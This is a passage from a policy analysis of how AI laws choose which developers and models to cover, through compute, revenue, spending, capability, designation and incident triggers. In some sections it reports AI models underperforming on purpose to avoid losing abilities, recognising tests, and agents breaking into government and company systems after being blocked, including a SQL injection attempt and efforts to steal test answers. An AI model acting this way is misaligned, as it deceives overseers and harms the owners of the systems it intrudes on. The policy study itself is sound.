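
They argue that only pretraining compute should count, because the scaling laws describe pretraining and because the developer of every fine-tuned version would have to measure again if fine-tuning counted. They also argue that fine-tuning takes too little compute to change the total much, but this argument has weakened as post-training has grown. The Commission and the American legislatures were right to count fine-tuning.

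Heim and Koessler also insist that compute should be only a first filter. It should determine which companies notify the government and test their models, and the test results should determine what safeguards they need. European law already works this way for online platforms, which must assess risks once they pass 45 million monthly users. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) adds that compute and cost may be the only workable proxies until government agencies can evaluate models well. Mistakes do little harm if developers that cross a threshold only have to register.

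This defence applies well to most of California's duties, which require disclosure. It applies less well to Europe's duties because they go well beyond disclosure, although how much a provider must do depends partly on what it finds.

### The objections, and what has happened since

Two prominent critiques of compute thresholds appeared in 2024. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Sara Hooker called such thresholds shortsighted and likely to fail. She objected that no government had explained why it chose 10^25 or 10^26 over any other number, and that researchers have a poor record of predicting which abilities appear at which scale. At the time, Hooker headed the research arm of Cohere, a language model developer, and Cohere based a primer for policymakers, *The Limits of Thresholds*, on her essay.

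Governor Newsom made a similar argument when he vetoed SB 1047 that September. He wrote that the bill's focus on the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised models might be equally or more dangerous. He also objected that the bill did not consider whether a model was used in a high-risk setting or with sensitive data.

Legislative staff saw part of the problem in June 2024, when their analysis for the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) said that models trained with 10^26 operations might prove harmless and that a model trained with 10^25 might one day cause a catastrophe. They were more worried about SB 1047's fine-tuning rule, which would have left the original developer responsible for a model until someone else fine-tuned it with at least 3 × 10^25 operations. The analysis noted OpenAI's statement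 that a model's behaviour begins to change after 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens. On a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, that much fine-tuning takes about 5 × 10^17 operations, around one sixty-millionth of the bill's fine-tuning threshold.

#### Better algorithms

Hooker pointed out that Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperformed the older Falcon 180B. The comparison overstates her case, because parameters are only one part of compute. Meta trained the small model on about 15 trillion tokens, whereas Falcon's makers used 3.5 trillion. By the 6ND formula, Falcon had 22 times the parameters but only about five times the compute. Even so, the newer model did better with less compute, and the trend has continued. According to *Sovereign by necessity?*, a developer in 2026 could replicate for single-digit millions of dollars a model that cost tens of millions to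 train in 2023. Cheaper chips explain only part of that fall, because chips don't improve that fast.

Leading developers have also stopped making every new model bigger. The AI news site Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports Epoch AI's finding that OpenAI used less pretraining compute for GPT-5 than for its predecessor. If OpenAI had kept to its earlier pattern, GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 operations. Under a law that counted only pretraining, GPT-5 would have ranked below its predecessor. Some laws also count reinforcement learning, which makes up part of the difference.

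#### Computation at run time

A model can also do better if its user gives it more computation when it answers (inference), so that it can reason for longer or produce many answers and choose the best. *Beyond Training* (2026) gives an illustrative example of an ability that needs 10^26 training operations in a model that answers at once, but perhaps only 10^24 in a model that reasons at length or samples repeatedly. If these numbers are even roughly right, the second model falls below both the European and the American thresholds. The paper finds no existing threshold that triggers a duty based on inference computation.

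*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) describes this as a threat to the whole approach, but also notes that gains from extra computation tend to level off until researchers find ways to use more. Someone who gave a model of GPT-4's quality 100,000 times the usual computation might waste most of it. The paper considers adding a lower training threshold for models that run with a great deal of inference. But whether that threshold covered a model would then depend on how people used it, which a developer can't know before training.

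Run-time computation has become far more important since Heim and Koessler wrote. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to November 2026, while total computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Recent developments have strengthened the objection about run-time computation more than any other, and raising or lowering a training threshold does little to answer it.

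#### Distilled and specialised models

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists distillation among the ways a developer can stay below a threshold while matching the abilities of a model above it. Some evidence suggests that abilities spread within months. In October 2026, the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's index of cyber capabilities, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, matched the scores of the best closed models from six or seven months earlier. Epoch doesn't attribute that to distillation, and an open-weight model may itself be very large. But a dangerous ability that one company has to report could be freely available from others six or seven months later.

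Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* offers the best reply, which is that the leading language models had consistently been those with the most training compute, so new dangers would probably appear in such models first. Anthropic's vulnerability-finding Mythos model fits this expectation reasonably well, since it came from one of the best-funded developers, but GPT-5 fits it less well. Compute still seems useful for predicting which companies will reach a dangerous ability first, but it seems to be a poor predictor of who will have it a year later.

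Newsom's point about specialised models is harder to test. Epoch AI searched for models above 10^25 in biology, audio generation and game-playing and found none, so a dangerous biology model would very likely fall below the threshold. Lowering the threshold to catch it would also cover many harmless models. By May 2025 Epoch knew of at least 324 models that had probably passed 10^23. The American laws would miss a specialised biology model at any threshold, because they cover only general-purpose models. Specialised models probably need a separate law, and their existence is a weak reason for not regulating the largest general-purpose models.

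### How many models are above the lines?

Public counts stop in mid-2025. Epoch AI then listed 33 models above 10^25 FLOP and another 22 that it couldn't rule out. Only two had estimates above 10^26: xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at 1.5 × 10^26. Eight of the 33 had no numerical estimate.

Outsiders can seldom tell whether a company near the threshold has classified its own model correctly. Developers often don't publish the details of training, so Epoch has to infer compute from a model's test scores. When Epoch tried this method on models with known figures, it was wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. Epoch calls its estimate for Claude Opus 4 speculative and thinks the true figure is between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26, a range that includes the American threshold. Inflection-2.5 is another close case. Its developer said it used 40 percent of GPT-4's compute,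 which would be 8.4 × 10^24 based on Epoch's estimate for GPT-4. Epoch nevertheless put the model at 10^25 because it outperformed an earlier model that had used that much.

The main forecast, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025), projects that the world's total AI compute will grow about fourfold a year. It assumes that 40 percent of this compute will go to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 percent after that. It divides this training compute among models of different sizes in the pattern of earlier years, when around nine-tenths went to models within a factor of ten of the largest. Running the simulation 1,000 times gave these cumulative totals, with 90 percent intervals in brackets.

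| End of year | Above 10^25 | Above 10^26 | Above 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 23 (18–27) | 0 | 0 |
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 0 |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 2 (0–5) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 10 (1–20) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 27 (9–56) |

Kumar and Manning's method passed a check against the counts for 2020 to 2023, but this was an easy test because they had built the model on data from those years. Epoch's count for mid-2025 is a fairer test. Epoch found 33 models above 10^25, and the midpoint between the forecasts for the ends of 2024 and 2025 is 34.

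There is only indirect evidence for December 2026. Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported in April that people expected tens of models to pass the European threshold in the coming months, which is consistent with the forecast of 77 by the end of the year. For the American threshold, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) predicted about 30 models by the start of 2027, close to Kumar and Manning's 24. Both forecasts extrapolate from Epoch's database, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, and Epoch's scenarios for that date ranged from 10 to 80.

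None of these figures is the number of models a law covers. Kumar and Manning include models that nobody sells in Europe and video generators that may not be general-purpose, but they leave out modified versions that might count separately. Epoch, for instance, treats DeepSeek's V3 and R1 as one model because DeepSeek made R1 by further training V3.

### A fixed line and a moving one

A fixed threshold covers more companies every year. Kumar and Manning found four models above 10^25 operations at the end of 2023, from OpenAI, Google and Inflection. Eighteen months later, Epoch listed 33 such models from twelve companies, including the Saudi oil company Aramco. Heim and Koessler reported that the amount of computation a dollar buys doubles about every 2.1 years. If that continues, a training run of 10^26 operations, which cost $70 million in 2024, will cost about $10 million in 2030, when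 Epoch expects more than 200 models above that level.

The regulator's workload grows too. According to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026), the EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff when the Commission's enforcement powers began in August. Kumar and Manning's forecast for the end of the year implies one employee for every two models above the European threshold. Bertuzzi reported that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, but that it had not committed to doing so.

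Raising the threshold would reduce the regulator's workload but would also exempt some very capable models. Of the 33 models on Epoch's list, a European threshold of 10^26 would have covered only Grok-3, Claude Opus 4 and perhaps a few of those without estimates. Under Kumar and Manning's forecast for 2028, raising the American threshold to 10^27 would exempt 54 of the 81 models it would otherwise cover. Better algorithms would probably make many of those 54 more capable than any model available when California passed its law.

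A threshold can also move automatically. Kumar and Manning considered a rule covering any model within a factor of ten of the largest so far, and forecast that it would cover a steady 14 to 16 new models a year until 2028. Hooker proposed setting the threshold at a percentile of the models released each year. Either rule would keep the regulator's work manageable. But under the factor-of-ten rule, a model can escape regulation because a competitor used more compute. In February 2025, Grok-3 would have raised the threshold to 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet that month, and it would have fallen below the threshold at Epoch's estimate of 3.4 × 10^25, though it was one of the best programming models of its time.

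Heim and Koessler recognised that cheaper computing and evidence that models are harmless are reasons to raise a threshold, while better algorithms are a reason to lower it. They suggested adding other measures as compute becomes less informative, such as test results to identify the most capable models and user numbers to identify the most widely used. Hooker also wanted an index of several measures instead of compute alone. Most of these measures are available only after a developer has trained the model, so a law that relied on them alone would not cover security during the training run.

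## Should the law attach to the company instead of the model?

A compute threshold selects companies indirectly, through the models they have trained. Ball and Ramakrishnan propose selecting them directly, an approach they call entity-based regulation. Their sample clause would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or who plans to spend that much in the current one. Only research aimed at general models counts, meaning models that could handle a wide range of intellectual tasks about as well as a person, so a bank's spending on fraud-detection software would not count. The law would then regulate how the company trains, tests, secures and uses its models, and how it runs the research behind them.

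A legislature could keep a compute threshold as the trigger but regulate the developer's conduct as a whole, which Ball and Ramakrishnan think could be a sensible intermediate step. California's SB 53 goes some way towards this by requiring a safety framework that covers internal governance and internal use.

### Risks that don't belong to any one model

A foreign intelligence service could steal a training method that lets it build very capable models of its own. The developer's existing models may be harmless, and testing them would not reveal the theft. SB 53 would probably not cover it either, because the security part of its framework concerns only model weights. Ball and Ramakrishnan also give the examples of a saboteur on the staff who disables a company's internal safety systems, and a company that quietly abolishes a governance body it had set up to prevent such failures.

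Other risks come from how a company uses its models. A company might have a powerful autonomous agent that lacks dangerous knowledge of biology, and a much weaker model trained on unpublished data about biological threats. Each might pass its own assessment, yet the agent could become dangerous if it could query the weaker model. A developer can also run hundreds of small models in parallel, each below any compute threshold. And if a developer uses a model with unintended goals to train later models or monitor the company's security, the fault can spread through the company.

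The attack on Hugging Face supports this argument fairly well, because California's attorney general alleges poor oversight and a flawed test environment, which are failings of a company. But the agents' skill at hacking mattered too, and measuring that skill means testing models. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that an entity-based law would still need some duties of that kind.

Supporters of regulating the company compare AI developers to banks rather than drug companies. A pharmaceutical company's later mistakes seldom make a drug it has already shipped more dangerous, so the law can approve drugs one at a time. A failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe financial product risky overnight, so much of American financial law regulates the bank. A proposal in Lawfare borrows more directly from finance. It would subject every frontier developer to a self-regulatory organisation whose rules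 would have the force of law, with appeals to a government supervisor and then to the federal courts.

Regulating the company also avoids having to define what counts as a new model. Developers constantly fine-tune models, combine them and connect them to other software, and a law that requires a report on each "new" or "substantially modified" model must define which of these changes count. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead have the company report at regular intervals on any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies it had found in any of its systems. It would also report between those dates if it made a decision likely to increase capability or risk substantially. Someone would still have to judge what is substantial, but the company couldn't avoid reporting by calling a new model an update.

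### Five ways to measure a company

| Measure | What it shows | How to check it | Whom it captures | How to avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | Sales, from any business unless the law says otherwise | Audited accounts | Established companies, including those outside AI | Live on investors' money and delay sales |
| AI research spending | Investment in building models | Audited accounts, with a breakdown by project | Leading laboratories, with or without customers | Relabel costs or have a partner pay them |
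| Compute spending | Money spent on chips and rented computing | Invoices and cloud contracts | Laboratories that train large models | Get computing free or cheaply from an investor |
| Compute owned | Capacity to train and run models | Chip sales, inspections, electricity supply | Cloud companies as well as laboratories | Rent the chips |
| Users | How many people rely on the products | Login and billing records | Makers of popular chatbots | Sell through other companies or publish the weights |

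Revenue is the easiest to check, because companies already calculate it. *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-Based Thresholds*, from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), also points out that several companies may train one model in stages, which makes it hard to say who bore the cost. This is a good objection to a threshold based on a model's cost, such as the $100 million in SB 1047, but a weaker objection to one based on a company's yearly spending, because each company would count only its own.

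But revenue is a poor indicator of whether a company is building anything dangerous. It also doesn't fit California's stated purpose well. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page describes an annual review in which the state must consider whether the definition of "large frontier developer" still picks out "well-resourced" companies. Yet the revenue test leaves out a laboratory with billions of dollars from investors and no sales.

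Spending on AI research is closer to the activity that creates the risk, but a statute has to define it carefully. The draft *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball, 2025) sets the threshold at $1 billion over 36 months. It counts spending recognised under standard American accounting rules, including staff, data and contractors but excluding general overheads. Under those rules, a company usually spreads the cost of a large chip purchase over the years it expects to use the chips. If it buys $1.5 billion of chips and spreads the cost over five years, only $900 million may appear in the first three.

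The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bipartisan bill, closes that gap by counting money paid or incurred, however the company accounts for it. But it also counts spending on security and evaluation, so a laboratory that had spent $980 million could take on heavier duties by hiring a $30 million security team. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) recommends excluding work done only to reduce risks to society, and requiring itemised accounts. The exclusion is sensible, but it gives companies a reason to describe ordinary engineering as safety work. An auditor would need the itemised accounts to catch them.

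A company test can count only spending on compute, which leaves out salaries and is easier to document. The original RAISE Act did this. But some laboratories get compute from their investors, perhaps at a price nobody else could obtain, so a statute should value it at market rates.

The total compute a company owns is the wrong test, because it would cover a cloud company that trains nothing and miss a laboratory that rents 100,000 chips from it. Owned compute is easier for outsiders to observe, though, and Caputo (2025) argues that regulators can find out which companies are scaling up by tracking the resources they need. A law could instead count the chips a company controls, whether it owns or rents them, but regulators would then need records from the cloud companies.

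User numbers measure how much harm a failure could do to people who rely on a product. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) suggests counting a model's commercial users for this reason. Ball's draft has a second threshold of 25 million monthly users in the United States, averaged over a year. Developers that reach it must publish how they intend their models to behave if children may foreseeably use them. The threshold counts only people who log in or send requests through the developer's software interface, so anonymous visitors to a website might not count. User numbers also don't reflect models that a developer keeps for itself, so they are a poor trigger for rules on theft or internal use.

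### Groups, spin-offs and other hard cases

A revenue test misses a well-funded laboratory that has no sales, but a test based on AI spending can cover it. The law also has to count a group's companies together, or a developer could avoid the threshold by dividing its spending among subsidiaries. If the law counts the group's total revenue, unrelated businesses such as a supermarket chain can push a small AI unit over the threshold. Counting only the group's AI spending avoids this.

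Much then depends on the definition of an affiliate. AGORA's text of SB 53 covers direct and indirect control but doesn't define control. Ball's draft treats any of three things as control, namely 25 percent of the votes, the right to appoint most of the board, or any other controlling influence. The FRONTIER Act appears to have a drafting mistake. All three parts of its definition refer to control through an intermediary, so on a literal reading a parent that owns a laboratory directly isn't the laboratory's affiliate. A court might well read the clause more broadly, but Congress could fix it by adding "directly or".

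The percentage matters for joint ventures. If two technology companies each hold 50 percent of a laboratory, Ball's rule adds both companies' AI spending to the laboratory's own. If five companies hold 20 percent each, the rule adds none of their spending unless one of them has a controlling influence. The rule can also unintentionally cover a start-up. A laboratory that spends $50 million a year and sells a quarter of its voting shares to a very large technology company would cross the $1 billion threshold because of that company's spending.

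If a parent company spins off its laboratory by giving the laboratory's shares to thousands of its own shareholders, nobody may control both companies afterwards. The new company might have no revenue from the previous calendar year, and so face none of California's heavier duties until the following January, even with the same staff and models. A law that counts spending over the previous 36 months has a similar gap unless it assigns the business's past spending to the new company. A short clause on successor companies would close both gaps.

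Ball and Ramakrishnan are not very worried about such manoeuvres. Courts already disregard sham corporate structures in some circumstances, and labour and banking law have tests for treating related companies as one. Regulators would also probably notice if a frontier developer suddenly split up, because there are so few of them. These arguments are persuasive for deliberate evasion, but ordinary investments and joint ventures can produce odd results without bad faith.

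Company accounts are least useful for a state-backed foreign laboratory. The state may supply its chips and electricity at no charge, and its accounts may never have been audited by anyone the regulator trusts. Read literally, California's affiliate rule might also combine the revenue of every company the same government controls. For these laboratories, a compute estimate or a count of domestic users is probably more reliable than a financial test, even though outsiders can estimate compute only roughly.

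A university with a teaching hospital can easily have revenue above $500 million, so SB 53 would subject it to the heavier duties if it trained a frontier model. New York's law would exempt it for academic research, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that the state also exempts Empire AI, a public computing consortium. A threshold of $1 billion in AI spending would exclude almost every university, with no need for a special clause.

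A rich company that trains one modest model is harder to classify. If the model used slightly more than 10^26 operations, California's heavier duties apply even if the company is years behind the leaders. The FRONTIER Act counts spending on AI development of any kind, so a carmaker that had put $1 billion into self-driving software would be over the spending threshold before it trained its first language model. Ball's draft counts only spending on frontier research, which seems better.

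### Is size a fair measure of danger?

*More on SB 53*, a newsletter article from before the bill passed, argues that a model trained with 10^26 operations is no safer when a lean start-up trains it, so a company's revenue is irrelevant if the legislature is worried about what models can do. Maldonado reaches a similar conclusion and wants a definition based on capabilities. The article also objects that SB 53 counts revenue from any line of business. About 9,100 American companies, including banks, hospital systems and retailers, had sales above $500 million in 2024, and each would face the heavier duties if it built its own frontier model.

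The straightforward answer to the second objection is to count something other than total revenue. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) proposes counting only revenue derived from AI. That works for a company that sells little else, but a company that adds a chatbot to its office software would have to decide how much of each subscription to attribute to AI. A spending test requires dividing costs in a similar way, although a research budget is usually easier to separate than a bundled price.

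The first objection is right about revenue and partly right about spending. A company that spends billions on frontier research is likely to encounter new dangers early, and its failures could affect many customers at once. Regulators also have too few technical staff to watch every developer. These are good reasons to regulate the biggest spenders first, but not to assume that smaller laboratories are safe.

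Small firms may also catch up. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that if dangerous capabilities spread widely, an entity-based law would no longer be adequate, although they think it would still be necessary. They admit they have no very good answer for the risks behind the frontier. They suggest a separate law if a manageable number of companies pose a particular risk, and heavy investment in protecting critical infrastructure if many do. This is the most serious limitation of their proposal, because open-weight models are now only six or seven months behind the frontier in hacking ability.

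Thresholds can also discourage growth. *More on SB 53* cites France, where extra rules for companies with fifty employees affect how firms grow. A company with $490 million in revenue has some reason to delay its next sale until January to stay under the threshold, but writing a safety framework costs little compared with the business it would lose. The effect would matter more if the duties included expensive audits or approval before release.

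### When both conditions must hold, and when either is enough

Adding a second test to a law can narrow its coverage if companies must pass both tests, or widen it if passing either is enough. California applies its heavier duties only to companies that pass both the compute and the revenue thresholds. The FRONTIER Act adds a spending test. To count as a large frontier developer, a company must have trained, or started to train, a model above 10^26 operations and, together with its affiliates, have had more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over the previous 36 months. Anthropic's framework requires a model above 10^25 operations and either $500 million a year in AI revenue or $1 billion a year in research spending.

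Four invented companies show the effect:

- **Laboratory A** has no revenue, spends $2 billion a year on frontier research and has trained a model with 3 × 10^26 operations.
- **Retailer B** has revenue of $40 billion, none of it from AI. It spends $100 million a year on AI and has trained one model with 1.2 × 10^26.
- **Laboratory C** earns $700 million a year from AI, spends $300 million and has trained a model with 2 × 10^26.
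- **Laboratory D** earns $2 billion a year from AI and spends $3 billion, but its largest model used 6 × 10^25.

| | California's heavier duties | FRONTIER Act, large tier | Anthropic's framework | Ball and Ramakrishnan's clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Laboratory A** | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| **Retailer B** | Yes | No | No | No |
| **Laboratory C** | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| **Laboratory D** | No | No | Yes | Yes |

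The FRONTIER Act's large tier covers none of the four. Because a company must meet every condition, the tier spares Retailer B duties that don't suit it, but it also exempts Laboratory A, which spends twenty times as much on AI. Scott Franklin, a Republican supporter of the bill, praised it in the Office of Rep. Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* for tying coverage to investment in AI research. The revenue condition works against that aim. The $50 million threshold has little effect, since a laboratory with any popular product will pass it, but the bill's top tier requires revenue above $5 billion and spending of at least $10 billion. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), companies in that tier must hire a licensed outside body to judge whether their safety measures are adequate. A laboratory that had spent $30 billion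 and earned $4 billion would be exempt from that requirement.

The bill does improve on an earlier House draft. ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* reports that the June version covered only developers with revenue above $50 million, so Laboratory A would have had no obligations under its frontier rules. Under the July bill, Laboratory A would at least have to publish transparency reports and report incidents. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the bill has been in committee since 23 July.

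Joining the tests with "or" closes these gaps, but each test can then bring in the wrong companies on its own. If revenue alone were enough, the law would cover thousands of companies that have never trained a model. An "or" works only if each test is a reasonable sign of frontier development, which is why Anthropic would require a compute condition in addition to any one of the alternatives. A well-funded developer can easily meet that condition, so its main effect is to exclude companies that earn or spend a lot on AI without training a large general model. Anthropic would be covered under any of these tests, so it has less at stake in the details than its smaller rivals do.

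The choice also affects enforcement. If "and" joins the conditions, the regulator has to prove every one, and a company can contest whichever figure is least certain. If "or" joins them, the regulator can rely on the figure it can prove, such as audited revenue, even if the research budget is in dispute.

The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Department official in charge raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds but not lower them. Because a company must pass all three to be in the large tier, raising any one could remove companies that still pass the other two, and only Congress could lower the threshold to bring them back.

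## Can capabilities, official designation or incidents serve as triggers?

A legislature can base duties on a model's capabilities, a public authority's decision to designate it, or an incident, rather than on the compute and money used to develop it. These triggers are more directly related to the danger than compute is, but they usually take effect later and leave more room for dispute.

### Building a capability trigger

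To write a capability trigger, a legislature or regulator first defines a dangerous ability precisely enough that two experts would usually agree whether a model has it. "Good at hacking" is too vague, but "can break into a defended company network without human help" might be precise enough. It then chooses a test, such as a simulated network, and sets a passing level, such as three successful break-ins out of ten attempts. A model that passes triggers a duty, such as withholding it from the public until the developer has added safeguards.

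The passing level is partly a statistical choice. If it is three successes in ten attempts, a model with a true success rate of 20 percent will pass about 32 percent of tests, and a model with a true success rate of 40 percent will fail about 17 percent. With a hundred attempts and a passing level of thirty, both error rates drop below 2 percent. The rule therefore has to fix the number of attempts as well as the score, and it should also specify which tools the model may use and how long it may take.

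California already has a capability trigger of a kind, but developers choose both the test and the passing level. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a large developer's safety framework must cover its thresholds for catastrophic capabilities and how it reviews test results before it releases a model or uses it extensively in-house. In a September letter to the US Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 19 other organisations asked for the government to set binding safety standards instead. A statute could do this by naming the capabilities and duties and leaving the tests to secondary legislation, where officials can replace them more easily.

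### Can the tests carry legal weight?

Officials would have to replace capability tests often. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had saturated its existing cyber tests, meaning that it solved nearly everything in them and they could no longer measure improvement. A saturated test can still show that a model has passed a fixed level, but it can't separate dangerous models from the rest if every new model passes.

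In May 2025, Anthropic could neither establish nor rule out that Claude Opus 4 had crossed the company's threshold for help with chemical and biological weapons, so it applied the stronger safeguards. A statute could adopt the same rule and impose the duty unless the developer can show that the model lacks the ability. Some harmless models would then carry heavy duties, but that seems acceptable because the developer is usually best able to improve the test.

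Test results also depend on the setup. *AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining* (Davidson et al., 2023) surveyed techniques such as better prompts and access to tools, most of which improved performance on the relevant tasks by as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would have. A test of one agent would also reveal little about what hundreds can do together. According to Mission Local, around 1,200 of OpenAI's agents found the message board that they used to coordinate before the attack on Hugging Face. The developer must also test the right version. The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI deliberately omits or removes safeguards while training and experimenting with its models, so a test of the public version could understate the danger of the version used inside the company.

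Another problem is that some models can tell when they are being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) asked models to distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and human judges 0.92. The concern is that a model that recognises a test might deliberately perform below its ability. In *Frontier Models Are Capable of In-Context Scheming* (2024), Meinke and colleagues let Claude 3.5 Sonnet find a document explaining that if it scored above 50 percent in arithmetic, its developers would remove that ability. Its accuracy fell from 99 percent to 34 percent.

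Meinke and colleagues built that situation to see whether a model would underperform, so the result doesn't show how often models underperform on ordinary tests. But a capability trigger creates a fairly similar situation, because a high score leads to restrictions.

All this is a strong reason not to let a low score release a developer from every duty, but a much weaker objection to adding duties after a high score, because a model can't easily demonstrate an ability it lacks. A model could steal the answers, as OpenAI's agents tried to do at Hugging Face, but breaking into another company's servers to pass a hacking test is arguably evidence of hacking ability.

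### Designation under the EU AI Act

Article 51 of the EU AI Act uses capability as the legal test for systemic risk. It covers general-purpose models with "high-impact capabilities", defined as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Training compute above 10^25 operations only creates a presumption that a model has them.

A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the threshold or of learning that it will. With the notification, the provider can argue that the model's specific characteristics mean it exceptionally poses no systemic risk. If the Commission finds the arguments inadequate, the model is still classified as posing systemic risk. If the provider never notifies the Commission, the Commission can designate the model as posing systemic risk once it learns of it.

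The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Annex XIII of the Act sets out the criteria:

- the number of parameters;
- the quality or size of the training data;
- training compute, or signs of it such as cost, time and energy use;
- the kinds of input and output, including biological sequences;
- test results, autonomy, adaptability and access to tools;
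- reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high once 10,000 registered businesses in the EU can use the model;
- the number of registered end-users.

The annex doesn't say how to weigh its criteria against one another. A small model distilled from a very large one could qualify through its test results, which closes a gap in the compute threshold. A model with modest abilities and a very large number of users might also qualify, though that case would be harder to make.

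A scientific panel of independent experts can prompt the Commission to act by sending it a "qualified alert" if the panel suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for the systemic-risk category. The panel must give reasons, but the Commission decides whether to act. A provider whose model the Commission designates can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new, detailed reasons.

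The Commission does not appear to have designated any model under Annex XIII so far, so the best evidence on how this might work comes from another European law. The Digital Markets Act presumes that technology companies above certain sizes are "gatekeepers" with special duties, but lets them argue otherwise. In February 2024 the Commission accepted that Apple's iMessage and Microsoft's Bing, Edge and advertising service should not be designated, even though they met the numerical thresholds. It rejected ByteDance's arguments about TikTok, and the EU's General Court upheld that decision. The successful rebuttals show that companies can overturn such a presumption. But those investigations took five months, which is almost as long as the six or seven months by which the best open-weight models trail the leaders in hacking ability.

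This flexibility makes designation less legally certain to some degree. A developer can estimate its compute before training, but it can't predict how an official will weigh seven criteria. It might sign contracts and release a model, then learn that heavier duties apply. Officials could also spare a national champion or punish a company that has annoyed the government.

Published criteria, written reasons, a right to reply and an appeal to the courts reduce these dangers. A legislature could also give a newly designated company a few months to prepare its documents but require it to secure the weights immediately. Designation still works better as an addition to a numerical threshold than as a replacement for one. If no duty applied until an official acted, an overworked or timid regulator could leave the whole industry uncovered. The Commission's evaluation unit, for example, had only 36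 staff in August.

### Reports, investigations and suspensions

An incident is the only trigger that requires no forecast. It can lead to a duty to report, an official investigation or a suspension order, each of which should have a different threshold. Reporting places little burden on the developer and may warn others, so even a near miss should be reported. An investigation is more burdensome and should follow when the report suggests a serious failure. A suspension can halt a company's business, so it should require evidence that the danger is continuing.

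Aviation is a rough precedent for using incidents as triggers. Investigators examine near-collisions even when nobody was hurt. In January 2024, a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 Max 9 in flight. Nobody died, but the American regulator grounded 171 similar aircraft the next day and let them fly again once they had passed inspection.

The EU AI Act lets the Commission require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Under SB 53, an incident triggers only a duty to report it, and only if it is very serious.

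### The 2026 attacks on government websites

The best-documented successful intrusion took place in Australia. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI's agent hacked Australia's Medicare website*, reported that an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a health statistics portal. It reached non-public files and wrote files to an internal server. OpenAI said the agent had accessed aggregate statistics and internal file names, and neither the company nor the government found evidence that it had reached personal records. Forlini and The Information's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Government, Prime Minister Says* date the breach to June, but an Associated Press story published by ABC News, *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026), dates it to 18 July.

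OpenAI discovered the breach in August, during a review of how its models had behaved in training and tests. It notified the Australian government on 10 September by emailing a department's generic address. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, said the agent had turned to unauthorised methods after the site blocked its access to information. He compared the portal's security to a fence that wasn't particularly high.

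*AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs the failed North American attempts from public web archives. On 17 June agents made more than 200,000 requests to a US Department of Education site. One request contained a crude SQL injection, a condition that is always true and can make a badly protected database return everything it holds. The agents seem to have been answering a question about school counsellors and racial bullying in four southern states, taken from a public web-search test. More than 10,000 requests carried a tag beginning "oai", which suggests, but does not prove, that OpenAI was involved.

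In Canada, 13 of 899 requests to the national library and archives carried attack code, apparently to find divorce records from 1905 to 1911. Cable and colleagues do not confidently attribute these to OpenAI. They also found agents probing other American sites aggressively without trying to break in, including those of state agencies in California, New York and Illinois, the three states with frontier laws. They found no case of these agents obtaining information that wasn't already public.

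None of these events would have counted as a critical safety incident in California. Nobody stole a model's weights, and nobody died or was injured, so neither the clause on weights nor the clause on loss of control would have applied. The Australian breach was arguably a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, which is one of the kinds of conduct in the definition of catastrophic risk, but it did not cause a catastrophe on the statute's scale.

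The remaining ground is deception, but the clause requires the agent to deceive the developer, and the published evidence shows agents attacking other people's websites. OpenAI took months to notice the Australian breach, which suggests poor monitoring but doesn't show that the agent hid anything. If OpenAI's logs turned out to contain evidence of concealment, the state would still have to show "materially increased catastrophic risk". The exemption for tests designed to provoke deception wouldn't help the developer, since a web-search test isn't designed for that.

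A different trigger would have given different results. Suppose the law required a report whenever a model gained access to someone else's computer system without permission and outside its developer's instructions:

| Case | What happened | Reportable under SB 53? | Reportable under an unauthorised-access trigger? |
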